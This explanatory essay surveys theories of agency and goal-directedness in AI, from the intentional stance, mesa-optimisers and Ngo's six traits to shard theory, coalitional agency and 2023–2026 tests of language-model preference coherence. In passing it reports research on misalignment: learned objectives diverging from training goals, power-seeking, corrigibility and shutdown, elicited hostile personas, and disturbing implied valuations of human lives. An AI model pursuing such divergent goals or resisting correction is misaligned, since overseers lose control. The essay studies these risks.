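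Dennett also thought that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are really there. In a passage quoted on a page titled *The intentional stance*, he writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". He imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone, competing with an ordinary human. They hear a woman on the phone ask her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to buy some wine on the way home. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian gets the same answer by tracing every turn the car makes, and can't understand how the human did it so easily. The human's prediction holds even if a road is closed, because the husband will take another.

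A Martian who never takes the intentional stance would miss something true about the husband, which counts against the idea that his agency exists only in the observer's mind. But which frame we should use still depends partly on what we want to predict. An engineer can draw the system's boundary around a language model alone, so that its only outputs are words, or include the software that carries out the model's commands, so that the outputs also include deleted files. If she is worried about her files, she has good reason to choose the second boundary.

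## What a fuller account of agency must explain

If the engineer's files disappear, she will want to know whether the system was trying to delete them or deleted them by mistake while trying to do something else. She may not be able to tell from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent pursuing a goal well can act exactly like one pursuing the opposite goal very badly.

Ngo gave a similar reason in 2020 for looking inside a system. Real systems have limited abilities, so they can pursue a goal without taking the best actions to achieve it, and he thought we could find their goals only by studying how they think. He wanted a cognitive definition of agency to replace both utility functions and Dennett's intentional stance.

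He also distinguished between what people or evolution selected a system to do well and what the system itself wants. Evolution gave insects instincts that keep a complex colony running, but no insect needs to understand the colony. Similarly, a program that trades shares very well might gain its owner a great deal of power without having power as a goal or understanding how its trades affect society.

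### Searching for a good option

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same distinction. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

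This definition distinguishes between two machines that make identical choices of fruit, which no behavioural definition could do. The machine that stores a value for each fruit and compares totals is an optimiser, while the one that looks up its answers in a long table is not.

Training algorithms are optimisers too, since they search for network settings that score well. When training produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its trainers used. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet some people decide not to have children.

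In another of their examples, a machine learns to navigate mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. Its designers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the doors, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. If the machine searches, it can still navigate skilfully after the change, even if its objective is wrong. A machine that had only memorised turnings would probably get lost. So the definition helps a designer see what could go wrong, but she still has to find out which objective her machine has.

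A fuller account of agency must explain what it means for something to be "explicitly represented". Ngo asked what, if anything, is explicitly represented in a human brain. The same problem can arise even for a simple machine that chooses between fruits. Suppose an engineer splits the value of an orange into a thousand small numbers, scatters them through the program, and has the program add them up before each choice. The machine still seems to represent the value. Now suppose the program never adds them up, and each number slightly influences the final choice instead. The machine makes the same choices as before, but it is hard to say whether it represents the value of an orange.

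Ngo also objected that the definition groups training algorithms with human planners. The usual training algorithm makes many small adjustments, each reducing the error a little, and never considers a long plan for changing the world. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. AlphaGo's network, which plays Go well without looking ahead, counted as an agent for Orseau and colleagues, but it would count as an optimiser under this definition only if someone found a search inside it.

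By 2022 Ngo was moving away from the term "mesa-optimiser". In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he says he expects real systems to fall between two extremes, one guided entirely by a reward function and the other trained on a reward function but no longer referring to it.

### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency in a way that avoids the question of representation. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, so it counts as an agent.

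Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left instead. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change over repeated trials should go left. It should also go left if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If we change both, it should go right again. A mouse that goes right out of habit fails this test, however much cheese it used to get.

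We can also find out what the mouse wants by breaking the link between where it ends up and whether it gets cheese. If it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it should then stop responding to changes in the ice.

These experiments work even for a single choice between left and right. Orseau and colleagues' method works poorly there because no goal can be stated more briefly than the choice itself. The experiments also exclude the twitching robot and the fruit machine that always follows "toss, then keep".

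The thermostat is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether its designers are included. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooling device, it would still turn the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the device, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which can no longer learn. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This seems right for thermostats, but it is awkward for an engineer who worries about what her system will do after training. She can still test whether the finished system responds when it receives information about a change.

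The method can also correct a designer's mistakes. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, to stop it from pushing users towards extreme views. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system could therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

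But the results depend on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal. The method also wrongly counts a person and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal. This is a problem for alignment research, since a perfectly aligned robot would share its user's goal.

### Ngo's six traits

Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they do. He thinks that being goal-directed, like being intelligent, requires a range of abilities, and he lists six of them:

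- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very good model of physics might leave itself out.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie whatever happens is less consequentialist in this sense.
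- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. A person torn between an impulse and a resolution lacks some of this.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change and doesn't just repeat old patterns.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list only as a starting point. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent and may have slight traces of the others. The rest of this comparison applies his remarks about question-answering systems and people.

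| Trait | Calculator | GPS navigator | Question-answering system | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | None | Almost none | Can be absent | High |
| Planning | None | Slight: compares routes | Can be limited to steps towards an answer | High, but not always used |
| Consequentialism | None | Limited: avoids traffic jams | Can be absent | Partial: people also follow rules |
| Scale | None | Slight: one journey | Can be limited to the present question | High: some people plan for centuries |
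| Coherence | None | Slight | Depends on the design | Partial: people have inner conflicts |
| Flexibility | None | Slight: finds a new route | Depends on the design | High |

Question-answering systems are the important case. In 2020 Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can while having none of the six traits. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful work without having goals of its own. He suggested that we see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. But he also argued that a system trained in a complex, open-ended world will do better if it thinks about the long-term effects of its actions, and that companies will find such systems more useful.

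High scores on the six traits don't by themselves make a machine dangerous, because its main goal might be to remain subordinate to people. A machine with few of the traits might still have power as a goal in itself.

A designer who wants to use the list needs to know whether she can lower one trait without changing the others. Some researchers hope to build "myopic" systems, which care only about the near future. In the interview with Filan, Ngo doubts that this can work for very capable systems. He argues that if a system is good at tasks that take a long time, something in its training must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods, and he had seen no way to do that without the system coming to pursue long-term goals. He and Yudkowsky agree that it would be very hard to stop an extremely intelligent system from treating people as means to its ends. Ngo is less sure that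 the traits are so closely linked in systems that are only somewhat better than humans, which might do useful research before they become good at seeking power. The list can't settle this because it leaves out how the traits affect one another.

### Goals made of concepts

None of the six traits determines what a system wants. Ngo proposes that an agent's goals are made of whatever concepts the agent has. These concepts may refer to outcomes, rules, or the agent's own thoughts. The person who won't take dishonourable money has a concept of honour, and her goal refers to it directly. We don't have to translate her goal into a ranking of states of the world, a step Ngo found difficult in 2019.

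A goal based on learned concepts can extend to situations that never came up in training. If the machine in the maze has learned to want doors, it will go to a blue door, because its concept of a door covers blue ones, but it won't if it has learned to want red things. Ngo expects goals to grow in a similar way. A system rewarded for collecting resources in a small simulation might come to want as many as possible anywhere. People care about distant countries and future centuries, though evolution never selected them for it.

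To predict an agent's behaviour, we would therefore have to know which concepts it will have, how they will extend to new cases, and how it will reason with them. Ngo admits that this looks intractable. Even so, the approach has persisted. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that advanced systems could learn "internally-represented goals" that generalise beyond the situations used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training. The phrase describes the danger well, but it leaves open the same question about representation that Ngo put to Hubinger and colleagues.

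### Health points and livers

Grace replied to Shah, roughly, that one could keep utility functions and just require that they describe something inside the agent. Ngo answered her in 2021 with an analogy.

Many games give each character a number of health points, and a character dies when the number falls to zero. We could prove theorems about such games, for example that having more points is always good. Suppose someone asks whether more health points would be good for real people. She argues that we must have something like health points because we die if we take too much damage. Critics object that defining health points by whether people die is empty. She replies that health points also depend on people's internal features, such as a tendency to die in a range of circumstances, but she still hasn't explained what a health point is.

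Ngo thinks expected utility is in the same position. It is interesting within some formal settings and clearly related to something important in the real world, but we don't understand the relation well. Using "expected utility" in place of "goal-directedness" makes arguments look stronger than they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, loved the analogy but drew a different lesson from it. Imagine a proof that rational doctors should decide whom to treat first by using a number with these properties:

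- Everyone has some amount of it at any time.
- People who reach zero very probably die.
- Similar injuries cost people similar amounts, so that a bullet in the thigh costs anyone five points.

This would be a huge advance for medicine, he argued, even if the proof left "damage" undefined.

Ngo agreed that it would be great if health points helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. But he thought things would go badly if doctors used health points to design treatments. An engineer who tries to maximise an artificial liver's health points won't learn much about cells, tissues, metabolic pathways or the liver's role in digestion. Similarly, he said, people who design an AI in terms of utilities neglect the concepts, instincts and desires that produce its behaviour.

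Both seem right about their own case. Kokotajlo's number would be useful mainly because of its third property, which lets a doctor who has seen one bullet wound predict how the next one will affect somebody else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us predict one agent's choices from its other choices, but it doesn't imply that similar training gives two machines similar utilities. Someone would have to discover that separately, probably by studying the machines themselves.

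Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, took a middle position. He thought the mistake was to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. One that encodes a single exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. He expected that if we used assumptions about how minds work to rule out such functions, the remaining ones would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. The functions needn't refer to the agent's own concepts, as long as we group states in a way that reflects those concepts. For example, if a fruit machine has no concept of colour, we could treat states that differ only in the colour of the stall as the same. Wei Dai had also proposed grouping outcomes, but by what optimisers select for rather than by what the agent can think about.

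Ngo replied that early AI researchers had spent decades trying to turn concepts into formal symbols and had failed badly, though he called the comparison loose. Shimi thought the task might be easier for someone who only wants to understand a system's behaviour than for someone trying to build a more capable one. He may be right, but his proposal depends on facts about cognition that Ngo says are missing. If researchers can find those facts, utility functions may be a convenient way to write them down.

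### Analysing concepts before proving theorems

Ngo examines what we mean by "goal" or "plan" before trying to write an equation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, defends a more ambitious version of this approach in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023). He argues that our present concepts are not good enough for aligning AI, and that we can't repair them one at a time because each depends on the others.

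One example is corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction. Intuitively, a corrigible AI thinks that it may be flawed, and that its ideas about its own flaws may be flawed too. To make this precise, we need to know what a flaw is, what trying to do something means, and what counts as the AI's self. Each question leads to others, and the inquiry soon gets stuck. A utility function is the best-known technical replacement for this kind of evaluation, but Benson-Tilsen says it captures only some of the properties we want.

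He suggests working on all the related concepts together. For each one, we would collect examples, intuitions, existing formal definitions, and statements that use the concept, and look for conflicts among them. We would stop once we understood the concept well enough to help with the related ones. For instance, some work on "action" would help with "decision", and work on "decision" might then lead us to revise "action".

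The alternative is to start from a rough concept and get on with concrete research, and he gives an example of how this can go wrong. A researcher hopes to make an AI safe by making it honest, because an honest AI would reveal everything it is up to, including what its plans would do. The researcher then trains a second system to read particular facts out of the first, such as where it thinks the cheese is in a maze. That may be good research, but the second system only learns to report facts that people can check, and the researcher had hoped to learn about everything else.

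He also thinks we can't drop the idea of wanting, even though it is confused. A very useful AI would have to choose actions for their results, and something must determine which results it aims for. If we avoid the word "wanting", we will probably need the same concept under another name.

Critics of this approach can say that lists of traits and careful distinctions yield no theorems. We predicted the fruit machine's choices among infinitely many lotteries from one indifference point. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under stated assumptions. Nobody can derive anything comparable from Ngo's six traits. He asked Yudkowsky for predictions made in advance, but his own list doesn't provide many either. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his method is an untested conjecture.

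One answer is that useful concepts often start out vague. Ngo points out in the interview that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He and Shah tried hard to find a precise technical argument leading from utility functions to advanced AI, and he concluded there wasn't one. He now thinks Yudkowsky also uses an imprecise concept, utility functions, to point towards a theory nobody has yet. If so, the two sides disagree more about where to start looking for that theory than about what we already know.

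### Values that depend on the situation

Most of these accounts assume that an agent has one set of goals and keeps it. DragonGod doubts this in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* and prefers shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In this theory, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. Each value grows stronger when it leads to reward, and it is most active in situations like those where it led to reward before.

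DragonGod's evidence comes from animals, which care about many things even though evolution selected for only one. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably spread because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake.

We could still write a utility function for such a creature if we included the situation in every outcome, as we did for the agent that valued red balls more on Tuesdays. DragonGod denies only that one fixed utility function over states describes it well. Whether one does affects how we predict behavior. Suppose training has taught a machine to go for oranges at busy stalls and apples at quiet ones, and we take it to a supermarket. To predict what it will go for, a shard theorist would ask which kind of stall the supermarket most resembles, while someone who assumes a single fixed goal would ask what the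 machine was trying to achieve at both.

One commenter accepted that values work like this but still expected agents to become more coherent. Through learning, their values would stop interfering with one another, and the agents would resolve the conflicts they noticed. They wouldn't become utility maximisers in every respect, because that would mean giving up things they care about. DragonGod similarly asked whether readers would take a pill that made them maximise a simple utility function, and said he wouldn't.

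Another commenter objected that people who refuse the pill might still build a machine that maximises a fixed goal. DragonGod replied that nobody can design a highly intelligent system directly and that we can only find one through processes such as training, which he expects to produce changeable values again. The commenter answered that you can always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal, however inefficient that is. This reply seems strong because the mind itself doesn't need a fixed goal. DragonGod calls the whole argument speculation and says he has low confidence in it.

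### Agents made of agents

Ngo had argued that as AIs became more intelligent, their goals would become more systematic, until the AIs cared only about filling the world with some simple pattern. His post *Coalitional agency* considers two reasons this might not happen. People might prevent it, and so might the AIs, since most agents have a reason to protect their existing goals.

In 2025, Richard Ngo set out to find a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from the parts of a mind to people, companies and countries. He thinks expected utility theory works well for single decisions between fixed options but poorly for agents that learn. Expected utility theory separates goals from beliefs, but an agent builds both from the same concepts, so learning a new concept can change both at once. Agents also often act on habits they picked up by trial and error, and only later work out why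 those habits succeed.

He takes part of his alternative from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can change the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is then a prediction held so firmly that it is easier for the brain to act than to give it up. He thinks this theory lacks an account of goals that compete within one mind, so he pictures an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that bargain with one another.

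Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value each extra cake as much as the last. They want to merge into one expected utility maximiser. Under standard assumptions, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs, so whoever has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so a tiny bribe could make it give everything to one of them. They might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, and whoever lost the toss would want to back out.

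A critic replied that the equal-weight agent could benefit both parties in expectation. Suppose each would get 10 cakes alone, but together they could produce 21 for whichever of them turns out to be easier to supply. If each has an even chance of being that person, each expects 10.5 cakes. Ngo accepted the arithmetic but objected that each would have a reason to lie about how hard they are to supply, and that the one who got nothing would have a reason to break the agreement. Another critic argued that any merger that wastes nothing must produce an expected utility maximiser, perhaps one chosen by a coin toss.

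The critics are right about parties who can foresee every case, know each other's wishes and keep their promises. Wentworth and Lorell's contract between John and David relies on much the same conditions. Ngo asks what happens without these conditions. He suggests procedures that give everyone a reason to be honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. He suggests that a mind might similarly use something like a betting market to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. He calls these ideas vague and tentative, and says they need much more mathematics.

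*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, and takes the logarithm of each probability as the utility of that outcome. To combine agents, it raises each agent's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to one across all outcomes. An agent in the combination benefits if its average utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

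Suppose one part of a fruit machine gives an orange a 96% chance, an apple 3% and a plum 1%, while another gives an orange 96%, an apple 1% and a plum 3%. Combining them with equal weights gives an orange about 96.5% and the other two about 1.7% each. The average utility of each part rises from −0.190 to −0.181 because an orange, the most likely outcome under both parts, becomes more likely.

The parts can't all benefit when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives an orange 90% and another gives it 70%, the combination gives it about 82%, which helps the second part and hurts the first. Lee and colleagues prove that any two parts with different probabilities face this conflict when there are two outcomes. They also prove that no part can gain without another losing if the parts average their probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen part decide. Eckersley had suggested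 handling moral uncertainty that way. In some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. A parent agent can also benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, as when a person does well in a busy team at the expense of her desire for sleep.

Their most practical result concerns the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile replies from it. They prove that if training strengthens a helpful persona without weakening any persona that agrees with it, and the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, then training must also strengthen an opposed persona to cancel the change. But designers usually train a model to change its behaviour, and the result is less informative about those cases.

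This account faces two difficulties raised earlier. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities can be split into as many different parts as we like, so finding such a split doesn't show that a system contains parts, any more than finding a utility function shows that the twitching robot has a goal. Requiring every part to benefit rules out some splits, but Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found these parts in any real network. Their model also treats predicting an outcome as favouring it. That may suit a system that brings about what it predicts, but a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance needn't want it to rain.

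Ngo now supervises research on similar questions at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Ngo's page *Richard Ngo* lists a recent project that treats one person's past, present and future selves as players with partly conflicting interests in a game. A young woman saving for her old age is in something like Alice's position. She can't ask her older self what it will want, and if its values have changed, she can't hold it to any agreement about how to spend the money.

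## What tests of language models show about coherence and goals

Researchers can ask a language model to compare the same two outcomes a thousand times, far more than most people would tolerate. Since 2023, they have used this to test models for several things that people call coherence or goal-directedness: whether a model's purchases fit a utility function, whether its stated preferences fit one, whether it makes the same mistake every time, and whether it uses its full ability on a task. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

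### Shopping tests

The first test came from economics. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. Depending on the version of the task, the goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker, ran each version 100 times, and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

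They graded the choices by cost efficiency, the measure that goes with Afriat's theorem. A score of 1 means the choices fit a utility function, and 0.95 means they would fit one if we overlooked waste of up to 5%. The buyer who bought a lot of whichever fruit was expensive scores about 0.67. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 for every pair of goods, according to a review by the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026, in *Revealed Rationality*), and scored higher than the human participants.

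The model's consistency fell significantly when Chen and colleagues wrote the prices the other way round, for example "half a point buys 1 tomato" instead of "1 point buys 2 tomatoes", even though the model could afford the same bundles in both cases. Its consistency also fell when it had to pick from a list of 11 bundles instead of naming its own.

A simple program can score a perfect 1 by always spending half its points on each good, because someone who maximised the square root of xy would buy the same bundles. However, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models on similar tasks and found that all four were significantly more consistent than simulated shoppers who chose at random. Andrews expects the test to be more demanding with more goods and more budgets, which are easy to add when the shopper is a machine.

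Language models have done worse on tests of other axioms. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in 2026 and found widespread violations, though fewer when the models reasoned at greater length. In 2025, Chadwick and colleagues built working money pumps against language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its score mainly shows that even an early chatbot could pass an easy version of the test.

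### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, extended the question from shopping to almost any kind of outcome. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually ten times for each prompt and with the outcomes in both orders. They measured the coherence of the models' stated preferences, meaning whether the answers fit a single ranking.

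Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome x a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If an orange has a mean of 2, an apple has a mean of 1, and both have a variance of ½, the model should choose the orange about 84% of the time.

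Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of the prizes. Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, the fitted utilities could have predicted badly, because Mazeika and colleagues chose the outcomes in advance and tested the utilities on answers they had held back. The utilities did predict less well for small models.

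The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula, especially in larger models. This is some evidence that the utilities exist inside the models and aren't only a summary of their answers. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although if asked directly it might answer that it has no such preference.

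When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", regardless of which outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't let it say so. When they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, their predictions improved. But a preferential gap could also produce a 50–50 average. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on the difference between a gap and indifference, and telling them apart would require testing whether adding a small bonus to one outcome makes the model prefer it.

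In their own checks, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions inside software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that other researchers have found that models' judgments shift with phrasing and order. Both findings can be true, because an average over many answers can be stable while individual answers change.

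All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend with size may not hold for their successors.

### Better versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers an orange to an apple, and riper oranges to less ripe ones, it should also prefer a riper orange to the apple. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven rungs. They had models choose between every rung and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given ladder and statement if it chooses each rung over the statement at least as often as it chooses any lower rung.

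On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1%. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but this didn't reliably affect how they compared those versions with other options.

Size didn't help consistently, as the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show, but reasoning did.

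| | Nano | Mini | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning off | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning on | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom, where their training texts presumably contain more disagreement.

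A model fails the test if its win rate dips even slightly anywhere on the ladder, even if its choices mostly rise with the rungs, as they did here. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass, because its win rate would never fall. Opus 4.6's average win rates were notably flat, so part of its lead may come from ignoring differences between rungs.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids usually differ a lot in value, while neighbouring rungs differ only a little. Models seem to have a rough ranking of outcomes that becomes unreliable when the outcomes are close in value. This unreliability matters to a designer because a system in use often has to choose between options that differ only in the details.

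### One ranking or several

The bell curves treat inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues suspected that some of it comes from several rankings. Suppose a committee has three members, who rank three fruits as follows:

- melon, pear, lemon
- pear, lemon, melon
- lemon, melon, pear

If a randomly chosen member answers each question, the committee picks melon over pear, pear over lemon, and lemon over melon, each two thirds of the time. The committee's overall preferences form a cycle, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

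Researchers asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. If a model has one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

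A machine can break the rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows the utilities of some outcomes to vary more than others. Suppose a melon has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of 4, while a pear and a lemon have means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 0.01 each. The machine will choose the melon over the pear 54% of the time and the pear over the lemon almost always, but the melon over the lemon only 64% of the time. These choices break the rule even though the machine has a single ranking. A full circle like the one about the athlete is stronger evidence against the model, because no choice of means and variances can produce it.

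Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model's answers required. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the runaway car required the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, more than the 2.6 for a large crowd of human respondents. Those of Google's Gemma 4 31B required only one for the car but about 3.1 for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", though they claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

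The extra rankings don't necessarily reflect values. Fitting the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, about city populations took about 4.9 rankings. Populations are factual, so some of the extra rankings probably reflect muddled knowledge. Lee and colleagues also proved that one can always split a set of probabilities into parts. Chawla and colleagues' mixtures often predicted held-back answers better than a single ranking did, which is better evidence for multiple rankings than the existence of a split.

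### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

If utilities drive behaviour, a model should work harder for outcomes it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced choices with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out answers. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

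| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
| --- | --- |
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. A plea improved the entries, so the models could write better than they had been. The entries got worse when the outcome was harmful, so what the sponsor would fund also had some effect on the models' writing.

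Zhou and Ackerman infer that the preferences in such surveys don't act as desires. That fits their tasks, but companies train models to write a decent essay for anybody, and this training might hide a desire that would appear in other tasks. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real. Mazeika and colleagues did find that their largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time in free answers, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire, but these answers are still only statements about what the models would do.

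In other settings too, models often endorse a position, for example on an ethical question, and then act inconsistently with it, according to a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that Zhou and Ackerman cite.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set preferences aside and studied mistakes. They wanted to know whether AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different and senseless each time. To find out, they gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

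error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

If a model answers a question with two possible answers wrongly with probability q, then under squared error, one of the three versions tested, its error is 2q, its squared bias is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q. A model that is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.1, and one that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9. The measure can go up as a model gets better because it is the share of error that comes from variance, not the total error.

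Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now out of date. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. They say their most robust finding is that scattered errors dominate on long tasks.

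Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. The team, which includes Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were much more scattered than the rest, although they were about as accurate. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. In fact, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

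The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic, perhaps because the few that remained came from fixed false beliefs or faults in the answer key. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

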